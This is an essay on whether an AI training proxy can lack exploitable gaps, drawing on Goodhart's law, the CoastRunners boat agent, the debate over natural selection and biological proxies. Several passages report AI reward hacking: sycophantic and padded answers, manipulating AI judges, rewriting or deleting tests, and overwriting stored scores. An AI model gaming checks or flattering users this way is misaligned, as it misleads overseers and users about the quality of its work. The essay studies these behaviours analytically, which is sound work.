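# Can a proxy reward be free of exploitable gaps? Goodhart's law, natural selection and AI training objectives

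## Proxies, targets and Goodhart's law

A proxy reward is a number that a training process computes and maximises in place of what its designer wants. Many AI systems learn from such numbers because a designer can rarely measure directly whether an answer was helpful or a program well written. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it stands for once people optimise it or use it for control. If the law holds for AI training, harder training on a proxy may produce less of what the designer wanted. Some writers contrast this with natural selection, which they say acts on survival and reproduction directly, with no proxy.

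### Reward, policy and gap

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system, called the agent, acts in an environment, and a program scores its behaviour with a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that maps situations to actions. In a language model, the policy determines which words follow a given prompt. Training changes the policy so that behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. This search for higher-scoring behaviour is called optimisation, and optimisation pressure is the intensity of the search. Longer training runs and more capable models both increase the pressure.

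The target is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can state or measure it. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) treat the target and the proxy as two scores for the same output. The target is the true score, which nobody observes. The proxy is the score that the training process computes from human ratings, another AI model's judgements or a program that checks answers. They define the proxy gap as the true score minus the proxy score.

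A proxy can differ from its target without doing harm. For example, a proxy that gave every output exactly twice its true value would be wrong almost everywhere but would still rank all outputs correctly. A proxy can do harm only if it ranks some behaviours differently from the target. An exploitable gap is a difference between proxy and target that allows a change in behaviour to raise the proxy score while lowering the target score, and reward hacking is gaining proxy reward through such a gap. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* defines a proxy as unhackable when no change of behaviour within a given set raises expected proxy reward while lowering expected true reward.

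An ultimate criterion is a test of success that is not a proxy for anything else, so passing it is the same as succeeding. For a sprinter who cares only about crossing the line first, doing so is the ultimate criterion. The photo-finish camera is a proxy for it, because the camera can malfunction.

### The boat race

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, December 2016) describes what became the stock example of an exploitable gap. OpenAI was training agents on CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The target was to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats, which most people take to be the point of the game. The proxy reward was the game's score. Players earn points for hitting blocks laid out along the route, not directly for progress around the course, but OpenAI assumed that a high score would go with a good race.

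The gap was in an isolated lagoon, where three blocks reappeared some time after a boat hit them. The trained agent drove in a large circle there, timing its turns to hit the blocks just as they reappeared. Although it repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and drove the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 per cent higher than human players.

The optimisation worked correctly. Circling scored more than completing the course, so a stronger optimiser would have circled more efficiently. DeepMind (2020) describes the case in terms of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". This means that the designer assigns a value to each position and rewards the agent by the change in value when it moves, so the agent loses reward when the value falls.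 In the simplest version, a boat that returns to its starting point gains no net reward from the trip, whereas the blocks in the lagoon gave reward on every lap. DeepMind's retelling suggests that somebody added these rewards to help the agent learn, but according to OpenAI's first-hand account they were the game's own score.

Clark and Amodei proposed several remedies, including imitation of human players and human feedback on the agent's behaviour. Human feedback has since become a standard way of training language models, but it also has gaps. Developers typically train a reward model, a second network that predicts which of two responses people would prefer, and then optimise the policy against its predictions. Wang and colleagues describe how this can produce answers that grow longer without getting better, and answers that agree with the user whether or not the user is right. When a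 program checks the output instead, a model can guess the correct answer and attach invented reasoning, because the program checks only the final answer.

### Who wrote which law

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, introduced it in "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", a paper for a conference in Sydney in July 1975. In a bibliography of its published research, the Reserve Bank of Australia identifies the paper as the first to mention the law and dates the printed volume 1976. Goodhart wrote that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (2023), which Goodhart co-wrote, uses the same sentence.

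The blog post *Goodhart's law* (2018) contains a first-person account of how the remark came about, but it names no source and so deserves some caution. According to this account, central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation and looked for something they could steer more directly. Each tended to pick the measure of the money supply that had shown the most stable relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. The account describes the law as a "humorous, throwaway line" that rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

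Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar conclusion from the evaluation of social programmes. He presented an earlier version of his paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell's law holds that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator for its decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator will distort the process it is supposed to monitor. In one of his examples, from Soviet industrial planning, nail factories made the largest nails when their quota was set by weight and the smallest when it was set by number. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) remark in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* that Campbell arguably has precedence over Goodhart. Campbell thought the American census and the cost-of-living index were relatively immune to the problem, and he urged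 researchers to find out why.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". FORRT's glossary entry *Goodhart’s Law* traces it to page 308 of *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), her article on audit in British universities, where the subject is examination performance. The general form of the law came a year earlier, in Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996), as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". Strathern cites Hoskin, and McIntyre (2000) describes her as restating the law after Hoskin. In Strathern's sentence, "target" means the number that people try to hit, which this report calls the proxy.

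These versions differ. Goodhart's is about a correlation, which can fail without anyone cheating. Campbell's is about people with a motive to corrupt a number. Strathern's sentence drops Goodhart's "tend to" and so sounds like a rule without exceptions, though none of the three proved such a rule. Machine-learning papers often use her wording under Goodhart's name, as Wang and colleagues do.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

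Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and Manheim and Garrabrant analysed them with small models. In these models, a regulator, meaning anyone who steers a system by a measure, has a goal G but can observe only a metric M. The regulator keeps only the states of the system in which M is above some threshold, and a higher threshold means stronger selection.

Regressional Goodhart arises from noise. Suppose that M equals G plus a random error. States with a very high M will then tend to have both a high G and a large positive error, so G will tend to be lower than M. If G and the error both vary normally around zero and by the same amount, a state that scores 10 on the metric has a G of 5 on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this effect occurs with every inexact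 metric. It is also the mildest form, since in their model G still rises as M rises. The tall team is better than a random one, but not as good as one would expect from its height. *Embedded Agency* treats this form as the easiest to beat, because a regulator who knows how noisy the metric is can discount the score accordingly.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system outside the range in which people observed the relation between metric and goal. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds faster than it was built for, so readings near its limit no longer predict damage as they did in ordinary weather. The same thing happens when an analyst fits a straight line to a curve that looked straight over the observed range, then selects for values far outside it. The goal can then fall while the metric climbs. Data from the ordinary range may not reveal this risk, so *Embedded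 Agency* rates extremal failures as harder to anticipate than regressional ones.

In causal Goodhart, the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the proxy and the goal. If someone builds windmills wherever a model predicts strong wind, enough of them will slow the wind. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be longer. A reward model that learns this correlation will reward length itself, and optimising against it will produce longer answers that contain no more information.

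Adversarial Goodhart requires a second agent with its own goals. The standard example, which Manheim and Garrabrant mark as possibly apocryphal, is the bounty that British authorities in colonial India offered for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it. Manheim and Garrabrant also classify Campbell's law as adversarial Goodhart. An agent that knows which metric the regulator will use can act in advance so that the regulator's selection serves the agent's goals.

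Only the adversarial variant involves an agent that seeks the gap. The other three need only a measure and someone selecting or acting on it, though Manheim and Garrabrant add that the forms often occur together and that an adversary can work through any of them.

A trained policy does not fit neatly on either side of this distinction. The boat-racing agent did not need to represent what OpenAI wanted or how the score fell short of it. Training tried many behaviours and reinforced those that scored well. One of them was far from ordinary racing, so the case looks extremal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses "adversarial" only for a policy that actively manipulates its proxy. The 2022 paper judged the models in its experiments too weak for such strategies, and warned that its results might not carry over to models capable of them. In 2026, Wang and colleagues listed manipulating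 AI judges and rewriting software tests among the known forms of reward hacking. They argue that some models learn to treat the evaluator as an object distinct from the task. This claim is stronger than saying that a score was undeserved, and it is harder to establish because blind search can produce the same behaviour.

### Hacking, tampering and learning the wrong goal

Wang and colleagues also mention reward tampering and goal misgeneralisation as synonyms or close relatives of reward hacking. Distinguishing the three is useful when asking whether a proxy can be free of gaps, and variations on the boat race illustrate the differences.

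The circling boat is a case of reward hacking. The game counted the blocks correctly and gave the agent the score its rules assigned to that behaviour, so the fault was in what the rules counted.

An agent that could write to the computer's memory might set its score to a billion without touching a block. This would be reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the machinery that computes, stores or delivers the reward. Even if the scoring rules were perfect, the reward would be worthless because it no longer came from those rules.

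Goal misgeneralisation means learning the wrong goal under a correct reward. Imagine that OpenAI had rewarded its agent only for finishing first, and that on every training course a line of green blocks led to the finish. The agent might learn to follow green blocks, which would win it every training race. On a new course where the blocks led into a lagoon, it would follow them there. The reward would never have favoured the wrong behaviour, but the agent could still have learned the wrong goal because both goals produced the same behaviour on the training courses.

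A proxy without exploitable gaps would end reward hacking in this narrow sense. It would not by itself prevent tampering with the reward signal or guarantee that a policy pursues the right goal in new situations. The distinction between hacking and tampering also depends on what one counts as part of the task. If a coding agent deletes the tests it was supposed to pass, one observer will say that it exploited a loose rule and another that it tampered with the measurement. Wang and colleagues classify both as "environment-level" exploitation.

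### A test that stands for nothing else

One of Campbell's cases was a teaching experiment in Texarkana in which the schools paid outside contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. When this came out, they argued that the agreed goal had been a higher score on that test, which they had delivered. If they had been right, the score would have been the ultimate criterion and there would have been no gap to exploit. Hardly anyone accepted this defence, since the schools had wanted educated children and the test score was a sign of how well they had been taught.

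Calling a proxy the goal does not make it the goal if people still want what it was meant to measure. But the contractors' argument had the right form, because exploitable gaps arise when a measure stands for something other than itself. The remaining question is whether there could be a test that stands for nothing else.

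## The claim that natural selection has no proxy to exploit

Natural selection looks like a test of this kind. Animals that survive and breed leave descendants, and no one scores them. Jacob Cannell made this point in 2023 while arguing with Steven Byrnes in the comments on a post Cannell had written for LessWrong, a forum for debate about AI risk. The post, *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, discusses whether human evolution should worry AI developers. A common argument is that evolution optimised humans for spreading their genes, that humans then invented contraception, and that an AI system may likewise fail to pursue what its training rewarded. Cannell answered that humans are a success by evolution's standard. He estimated that, measured by copies of their genes, they score more than 10,000 times higher than a typical great ape species.

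Byrnes suggested that natural selection could count as reinforcement learning, with the genome as the policy and inclusive genetic fitness as the reward. Inclusive fitness counts the gene copies an individual passes to its own offspring and those it helps others with the same gene pass on. Cannell disagreed. He argued that a reward function is by nature a proxy, which either engineers write to approximate something they cannot state exactly or evolution builds into an animal's brain. In his view, natural selection has no such function, and its "objective" is only the tendency of replicators to replicate, much as entropy tends to rise. Byrnes objected that some rewards, such as winning a board game, are not proxies for anything else.

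Cannell also thought that inclusive fitness was probably only a crude approximation to whatever evolution selects for. This does not count against his claim, because inclusive fitness is a quantity that biologists calculate, and their calculation does not determine which animals survive.

### The argument in steps

Cannell's remark was brief. Spelled out, the argument behind it runs as follows:

1. An exploitable gap requires a measure and something else that the measure stands for.
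2. Natural selection acts through actual survival and reproduction, which stand for nothing further.
3. So no trait can pass the test without its bearers really surviving and reproducing.

A moth whose colouring hides it from birds deceives them, but it does not exploit a gap between a proxy and survival, because avoiding predators is part of surviving. A chatbot that wins a high rating by flattering its user does exploit a gap, because the rating was supposed to indicate a good answer and the answer was not good. The user's judgement is a proxy for the quality of the answer, whereas the bird's eyesight is one of the hazards the moth has to survive.

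The first step follows from the definition of an exploitable gap, so the argument depends on the claim about survival and reproduction. That claim is vague about whether the test is how many offspring an organism leaves or how many it could be expected to leave. It is also vague about what has to survive (a gene, an animal or a species) and for how long.

### Actual and expected offspring

The simplest definition of fitness is the number of offspring an individual actually leaves. Under this definition the argument holds, but almost trivially, because an animal can only increase its fitness by leaving more offspring.

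Critics of Darwinism have long complained that "survival of the fittest", Herbert Spencer's phrase for natural selection, is circular. If the fittest are by definition those that survive, the phrase means only that survivors survive. The definition also fails to distinguish luck from ability. If lightning kills one of two genetically identical moths before it breeds, the dead moth has a fitness of zero and its twin may have a fitness of several hundred, though nothing about the moths explains the difference.

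Philosophers of biology commonly answer the complaint by defining fitness as a propensity, meaning the average number of offspring that an organism with given traits would leave in a given environment. Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, gives an example of how such averages behave. If 1 per cent of moths survive to breed and each survivor has 300 offspring, the average is 3 per moth. A gene for darker colouring that raises survival to 1.33 per cent raises the average to 4. Starting from equal numbers, the darker type makes up almost 90 per cent of the population after seven generations. Under this definition, the statement that fitter types tend to leave more offspring has content, because a fit moth can die childless and an unfit one can happen to survive and breed. Biologists can also investigate which traits make a moth fit,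 for example by recording which colours birds overlook.

Under the propensity definition, however, the number of offspring an animal actually leaves is a noisy measure of its fitness. According to a standard result in population genetics, a new mutation that raises expected offspring by 1 per cent has only about a 2 per cent chance of spreading through a large population. Otherwise chance eliminates it, usually while it is still rare. The families that leave the most offspring in any one generation will therefore tend to be lucky as well as fit, which is an example of regressional Goodhart.

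This noise does not create an exploitable gap. A trait's propensity is the average number of offspring that its bearers would leave, so no trait can raise the average number of actual offspring while lowering the propensity. In the terms used to define an unhackable proxy, expected proxy reward equals expected true reward. The claim about survival and reproduction therefore holds under either definition of fitness, provided that everyone agrees whose offspring to count and over what period.

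### Whether selection has a single criterion

Sotala doubts that natural selection optimises fitness at all, in a post that Byrnes lists alongside Cannell's in his review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025). Sotala imagines someone breeding moths for light colour. One gene has a light version and a dark version, and each moth carries two copies. Among 100 moths, 36 have two light copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets moths breed if they look light enough, which includes all of those with two light copies, three quarters of those with one of each and half of those with two dark copies.

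Suppose each of the 80 chosen moths contributes 100 eggs or sperm to the next generation. The light version of the gene goes from 120 copies to 5,400, a fitness of 45, and the dark version from 80 copies to 2,600, a fitness of 32.5. The breeder was optimising for light moths, and the fitness figures record how strongly this favoured the light version. Sotala therefore finds it odd to say that the breeder was optimising for fitness. Whatever a process selects will have the highest fitness, which Sotala calls "tautological". The arithmetic would be the same if birds did the choosing, so Sotala concludes that natural selection also optimises for particular traits and that fitness only measures how strongly it does so.

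These traits can reverse. Dark moths spread in English cities when factory soot blackened the surfaces they rested on, and light moths returned when the pollution cleared. Some bacterial populations repeatedly gain and lose a toxin. A strain that makes both the toxin and its antidote kills its competitors and takes over. Once every survivor is immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so strains that have stopped making it do better. The antidote then becomes useless too and disappears, which leaves the population vulnerable to the toxin again.

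A commenter on Sotala's post replied that cause and effect run in different directions in breeding and natural selection. A breeder could choose light or dark at random, and that choice would determine which moths reproduce. In the wild, the surroundings determine which moths survive, and the favoured colour depends on which ones do. One can also describe the changing preferences as a single preference for whichever colour matches the background. Sotala was not persuaded, and compared the bacteria to a game-playing program that its trainers reward first for winning and then for losing.

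The commenter's argument is stronger. Anyone who knows that birds easily spot pale moths on sooty bark can predict that dark moths will spread, and the prediction relies on survival as the common factor. Nobody could predict the next change from a bare list of the traits that selection has favoured at various times. But the no-proxy argument needs Sotala's idea that fitness is a figure biologists work out afterwards. If that is right, nothing in nature computes fitness, so an organism has no score to inflate.

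### A gene that gains while its carriers lose

Mice carry most of their genes in two copies, one from each parent, and each copy normally has an even chance of entering a given egg or sperm. When the odds are even, a gene can spread reliably only by helping its carriers, or relatives who share it, to reproduce.

The t-haplotype, a long stretch of DNA found in house mice, breaks this rule. A male with one copy can pass it to 90 per cent or more of his offspring instead of half, because it impairs the sperm that lack it. Many variants kill embryos that inherit two copies, and others leave males with two copies sterile.

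A simple model gives an idea of the cost. Assume that males pass on the t-haplotype to a share *d* of their offspring, that females pass it on fairly, that one copy is harmless and that two copies always kill the embryo. Let *h* be the share of adults that carry one copy. If they mate at random, *h*/2 of eggs and *dh* of sperm contain the t-haplotype, so the share of embryos that die is *dh*²/2. The t-haplotype spreads until these deaths cancel out its advantage in sperm, which happens at

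*h* = 1 − √(1/*d* − 1).

If transmission is fair, *d* is one half and *h* is zero, so the population loses the t-haplotype. If *d* is 0.9, *h* is two thirds and a fifth of all embryos die. Wild mice carry the t-haplotype less often than such models predict, and biologists have proposed several explanations for the difference. But the t-haplotype does persist in wild mice, despite the harm it does.

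Whether the t-haplotype exploits a gap depends on whose success counts. There is no gap if success means the number of copies of the t-haplotype in the next generation, since those copies really exist. But the t-haplotype does exploit a gap if success means how well the mice reproduce. Under fair transmission, a gene's spread is a good proxy for its carriers' reproduction, but the t-haplotype increases its own spread while reducing how well its carriers reproduce.

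Biologists call elements that spread in this way gene drives. A commenter on Cannell's post pointed out that they score very highly as genes, and that other genes in the same animals gain by suppressing them. A population can therefore contain genes that work against one another even though each scores well as a gene. In this case, the claim that natural selection has no exploitable gap is true for genes but not for mice.

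### Selection towards extinction

The period over which one counts matters just as much. Another commenter on Cannell's post, TekhneMakre, described a gene with two effects. Its carriers reproduce slightly more than other members of the species, but each copy of the gene makes every member, carriers included, reproduce slightly less. The gene spreads until every member has it, even if the species then dies out.

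Some invented figures show how this can happen. Suppose that animals of some species reproduce without mates, and that those lacking the gene leave 1.2 surviving offspring each while the gene is very rare. This number falls steadily towards 0.72 as the gene spreads, but carriers always leave 10 per cent more offspring than non-carriers. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers therefore grows by a tenth every generation, and the gene goes from 1 per cent of the population to 99 per cent in about 97 generations. Once every animal carries the gene, each leaves 0.79 offspring on average, and a population of a million would fall to a single animal in about 60 generations, even though no animal at any stage would have left more offspring without the gene.

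Sotala gives a milder example from a textbook. In a population of fruit bushes, some plants evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weakens the neighbours and leaves more water and nutrients for the plants with trunks. Trees replace the bushes. But growing a trunk takes a lot of resources, and once all the plants are trees they shade one another. They therefore produce less fruit than the bushes did, which means natural selection has lowered the population's average fitness.

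TekhneMakre concluded that evolution promotes genes that increase their share of the population, whatever happens to the total. Someone objected that, by that measure, a gene that cut a population from a million to ten while raising its own share to 100 per cent would be a perfect success. Cannell preferred to count total copies, and argued that species and local groups are also replicators. A gene that does too much damage can fail in the long run, so selection favours groups with some protection against such genes. TekhneMakre accepted that groups compete but thought that nearly all selection happens among genes within a species.

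TekhneMakre is right about the arithmetic inside the population. Selection between populations cannot stop the gene from spreading in a population where it has arisen. It acts only afterwards, by leaving the world with more populations in which such genes seldom arise. TekhneMakre added that the two ways of counting roughly agree while a species has room to grow, and diverge once it has filled the available space. The arithmetic does not show how often real populations drive themselves extinct like this.

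The choice of period matters even when no gene harms other individuals. Suppose two types of annual plant grow in a place where wet and dry years alternate. The first leaves 4 surviving seedlings per plant in a wet year and 0.2 in a dry one, an average of 2.1 a year. The second leaves 1.5 every year. Over two years, the first type shrinks to 0.8 times its original number (4 × 0.2), while the second grows to 2.25 times its original number (1.5 × 1.5). Expected offspring next year is therefore an unreliable proxy for the growth of a lineage.

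### Persistence

Some biologists and philosophers avoid choosing between genes, organisms and species by making persistence the general criterion. According to *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026), any system adapts if its features vary at random over time, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it, so that improvements can accumulate. The system leaves short-lived states quickly, so an observer will usually find it in a durable one.

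Such a system need not have a population or produce offspring, so ordinary natural selection is a special case. Arthur's examples include Pando, a grove of quaking aspen that spreads by cloning itself, and the modern nitrogen cycle, which has lasted about 2.7 billion years while the species that carry it out have changed. To show how effective the process can be, Arthur uses a combination lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Random guesses at the whole combination, one per second, would take about 10²⁵ years to find the right one. If each wheel stays fixed once it shows the correct letter, the search takes about ten minutes.

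Persistence is an attractive candidate for an ultimate criterion because a thing that persists does so in fact, not just in appearance. But someone still has to specify what must stay the same and how much it may change. Arthur defines persistence as the time a feature takes to change by a set amount. In a finch population where a share *p* have long beaks, which give a small advantage *s*, this time is proportional to 1/(*sp*(1 − *p*)).

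By that formula, a population with 1 per cent long beaks is about 25 times as persistent as one with 50 per cent, and exactly as persistent as one with 99 per cent. A population that has barely begun to adapt therefore gets the same score as one that has almost finished. TekhneMakre's gene is just as hard to classify. Every member of the species carries it until the species goes extinct, so whether it succeeds still depends on whether we measure its share of the population, its number of copies or the survival of the species.

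In its widest form, the persistence view covers anything that lasts, including ideas and rocks. Arthur takes a narrower view, arguing that many processes of change fall outside the framework, but the paper includes neural networks among its examples of cumulative selection. If natural selection has no exploitable gap because what persists really persists, the same seems to be true of a neural network in training.

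### Whether the claim is trivial

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent. A program computes the loss, a measure of error for which lower is better, and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its parameters, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. This process favours only low computed loss. A network cannot succeed by that standard without really having a low computed loss, just as an animal cannot leave descendants without really leaving them. The boat that circled in the lagoon really did have a high score. If success means whatever a process selects for, then no process can have an exploitable gap, and the claim about natural selection is true but does not distinguish natural selection from other processes.

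TekhneMakre raised a version of this objection against Cannell. Anyone can run a large search, pick an extreme result and claim that the search was for that result all along. By this standard, no search ever goes wrong. Cannell came close to doing this when he defined evolution's utility function as whichever function describes the direction in which evolution moves. A function chosen this way will fit any history, including one in which humans died out.

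Elsewhere, though, Cannell made a claim that could have turned out false. He said evolution would have failed by its own standard if intelligent species had repeatedly become too clever to reproduce and gone extinct, leaving ruins behind, and he knew of no such ruins. This is a real test, but only because Cannell chose survival of the species as the measure of success before looking at the result.

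Byrnes added that we cannot tell from the past which measure of evolution's success is the right one. Evolution so far can be described as a search for more physical copies of DNA. It can be described equally well as a search for copies of DNA whether physical or simulated, or for copies of anything that does the same job as DNA. These descriptions differ only in cases that have not yet arisen. For example, if people one day moved their minds onto computers, the outcome would be a disaster by the first description but could be a great success by the others.

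### Signals and events

The best reply to the charge of triviality is that natural selection and AI training work differently, however success is defined. In AI training, a policy acts, a person or program observes the result, the observation is turned into a score, and the score determines how the parameters change. The score can become inaccurate at each stage. A rater may misread an answer, a software test may miss a fault, or an agent may overwrite the stored score. The parameters then change just as they would if the score were accurate.

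Natural selection has no such chain. It does not depend on a record of births and deaths, so there is no record to falsify. When an owl eats a mouse that has not yet bred, the mouse will have no offspring, whether or not anything records or reports its death. An opossum that plays dead may fool a predator, but it can still breed afterwards, and it could not gain descendants by faking a birth.

A computed loss is a signal because engineers use it in training for the information it carries about something else, such as the quality of an answer, and that information can be wrong. Natural selection does not rely on any information carried by a mouse's death. This difference remains even though, as a critic could correctly point out, a loss is also a physical event, made up of electrical charges in a chip, and overwriting a network's parameters removes the old version as surely as death removes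 a mouse.

The reply succeeds, but it establishes less than the no-proxy argument seemed to establish. That argument relies on two different facts: natural selection has no purpose, and it has no signal to corrupt.

If natural selection has no purpose, behaviour has no target to miss, so exploitable gaps are ruled out by definition. This doesn't help AI developers, because they want something from their systems, and a gap becomes possible whenever somebody wants something from a selection process. In Sotala's example of a moth breeder, the breeding follows the same equations as natural selection, but the breeder wants light moths and judges them by eye, so a dark moth dusted with chalk would pass.

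Natural selection works without a signal, and engineers could in principle copy that mechanism. They could let programs copy themselves whenever a chosen event actually happens, without computing a score. This would protect against false readings and altered scores, but not against a badly chosen event. If each boat in OpenAI's racing game had copied itself whenever it hit a block, there would have been no score to tamper with, but boats that circled in the lagoon would still have outnumbered the ones that finished the race.

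Nobody designed animals for a purpose, but their brains contain signals, such as sweetness and pain, that have helped them survive but can also lead them to act in ways that don't.

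## The proxies that evolution built into organisms

An animal cannot use its own fitness to decide what to do next, because its number of surviving offspring is settled only after thousands of decisions and does not show which of them helped. Animals instead act on signals that arrive sooner, such as taste, pain, hunger and sexual desire. These signals are proxies for fitness, so animals depend on proxies even if natural selection itself has none.

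Donald Campbell, the psychologist behind Campbell's law, called such internal tests vicarious selectors, because they stand in for selection by survival. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of an animal whose sense of taste makes it spit out a bitter berry that might have killed it. Even a bacterium has such a selector, which makes it change direction when the concentration of food around it falls or that of a poison rises. Selectors that evolved later often predict the results of older ones. For example, pain makes an animal pull back from thorns, and sight lets it avoid a thorn bush before it feels any pain. Campbell called this arrangement a nested hierarchy.

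Biologists and psychologists disagree about whether these signals combine into a single score. Heylighen holds that they do not and that each selector deals with its own part of the problem. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, argue that an animal must rank its options to choose consistently, which implies a common scale. They cite evidence that dopamine, a chemical that carries signals between nerve cells, serves as a rough estimate of value drawn from many parts of the brain. The two views are compatible if the brain compares a few options at a time without calculating a total for the animal's life.

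Heylighen accepts that a vicarious selector can be wrong, as when a sweet fruit is poisonous, but says natural selection "will ruthlessly weed out" organisms that make such mistakes systematically. That claim is too strong. Selection can remove a mistake only if some animals inherit a tendency to avoid it, and it cannot have removed mistakes about things that no ancestor encountered.

### Rods, bottles and solar panels

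A newly hatched herring gull pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. In 1950 the ethologists Niko Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck published experiments in which they showed chicks a series of models and counted the pecks. A thin red rod with three white bands drew about a quarter more pecks than a realistic model of a gull's head. Ethologists call an object that triggers a stronger response than the natural one a supernormal stimulus. The chick's proxy for food is a thin, red, contrasting shape, which is reliable in a gull colony. The experimenters made an object that had more of these features than any bill has but provided no food. This gap in the proxy had not harmed gulls before then because chicks don't encounter such objects in the nest.

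Males of a large brown beetle in Western Australia, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, mistake discarded beer bottles for females. They search for mates from the air, and a female is big, brown, shiny and covered in small pits, as is the base of a type of beer bottle called a stubby. The entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz, who described the case in 1983, put four bottles on open ground, and two of them attracted males within half an hour. They saw six males on bottles in all, and none left until someone removed it. These visual features were a reliable proxy for a mate until people began throwing away objects that matched them better than females did. Six beetles are enough to show that males make this mistake, but not whether it reduced the population.

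Insects that lay their eggs in water face a similar problem, which researchers have measured better. Light reflected from a flat water surface is horizontally polarised (its waves vibrate mostly from side to side), and mayflies use this to find water. Gábor Horváth and colleagues (2010) measured the light reflected from solar panels and counted the insects that came to different test surfaces in the field. Water typically polarises between 30 and 70 per cent of the light it reflects, whereas the panels polarised almost all of it at some angles. Mayflies and several other groups made egg-laying movements over the panels more often than over water. Eggs laid on a panel dry out and die. Ecologists call this an ecological trap, a place that animals prefer even though they do worse there. Dividing the panels with white lines, which do not polarise light, reduced the number of insects they attracted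 by a factor of 10 to 26.

In all three cases the animal's senses worked properly and an unfamiliar object misled them. Addictive drugs act on the brain's reward signal instead. Bursts of dopamine normally follow unexpected rewards and strengthen the brain connections that led to them, so the animal repeats whatever helped. Cocaine and heroin raise dopamine without any such benefit. John and colleagues describe the result as a failure of the brain's proxy for value. The brain overvalues actions connected with the drug, while its sensitivity to dopamine falls, so the user needs larger doses and finds other activities less rewarding. In AI terms, the beetle's mistake resembles reward hacking, while the drug's effect resembles reward tampering because the drug interferes with the reward signal itself.

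Michael Bozarth and Roy Wise (1985) let rats give themselves heroin or cocaine intravenously, at any hour, for 30 days. By the end, 36 per cent of the rats on heroin and 90 per cent of those on cocaine had died. These figures reflect the drugs' toxicity as well as their appeal, and a caged rat has little else to do. John and colleagues point out that most people restrain such impulses every day, with help from laws and social customs.

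John and colleagues discuss an argument by the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1988) that people who take drugs show by doing so that they prefer them. Under this definition of preference, addiction cannot count as a failure.

### Signals between animals

Beer bottles attract beetles by accident, but when the fake is an organism that benefits from the response, natural selection can improve it. Reed warblers, for example, judge how much food to bring partly by how fast their nestlings call. A cuckoo chick in a warbler's nest needs as much food as a whole brood, and Nicholas Davies, Rebecca Kilner and David Noble (1998) found that it also calls about as fast as a whole brood. When they put a single blackbird chick of similar size in the nest, the warblers brought less food than they would have for a cuckoo. When they also played recordings of a cuckoo chick, the warblers brought as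 much.

A peahen also relies on a proxy when she chooses a mate. She cannot observe how many descendants a male will give her, so she chooses by appearance. *Is Fisherian runaway gradient hacking?* (2022) explains that deaths from predators provide sparse information about which adult males are fit, while a large tail is easy to see. A male that has survived with one may well be agile and good at finding food.

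The statistician and biologist Ronald Fisher described in 1930 how such a preference can exaggerate an ornament until it harms its bearer. Suppose that 100 long-tailed and 100 short-tailed males hatch. Predators catch many of the long-tailed males, so only 50 survive to breed, compared with 80 of the short-tailed males. Each of 100 females mates once, and 40 of them accept only long-tailed males. The other 60 mate at random, about 23 with long-tailed males and 37 with short-tailed ones. The long-tailed males therefore get 63 matings and the short-tailed males 37, even though long-tailed males are much more likely to die young.

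If these shares hold, long tails keep spreading until every male has one, and half of all males then die before breeding instead of a fifth. But the shares may change, because a choosy female's offspring tend to inherit both her preference and their father's tail. As the tail spreads, the preference can spread with it, which favours still longer tails. Biologists call this feedback Fisher's runaway process. It stops when the loss of males to predators or hunger outweighs the extra matings.

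An ornament can remain informative if animals gain nothing by faking it. According to costly signalling theory, which the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed in 1975, a signal stays reliable when it harms weak animals more than strong ones. Suppose a surviving male mates once on average, or 1.5 times if he has a long tail. If the tail lowers a strong male's chance of survival from 80 to 70 per cent, his expected matings rise from 0.8 to 1.05. If it lowers a weak male's chance from 60 to 30 per cent, his expected matings fall from 0.6 to 0.45. Only strong males gain by growing long tails, so a female who chooses a long-tailed male gets a strong mate.

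Biologists also recognise index signals, which an animal cannot fake because they depend directly on the quality they indicate. Many biologists thought that the red and yellow carotenoid pigments of birds and fish were either costly signals or index signals. But John and colleagues report that some male fish make a different pigment of similar colour that may be easier to make, and that some male birds have feather structures that make the same amount of pigment look brighter. Biologists still disagree about how common honest signals are. Some treat costly signalling as a general principle, and others reject it as a mistake.

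### Whether selection makes a proxy worse

John and colleagues propose that these cases, along with Goodhart's law in economics and reward hacking in AI, are instances of one process, which requires no intention. A regulator is anything that selects or rewards others, such as a government, a peahen or a brain circuit, and it uses an imperfect proxy for its goal. The things it selects or rewards then change in ways that raise the proxy, which creates pressure that makes the proxy a worse guide to the goal.

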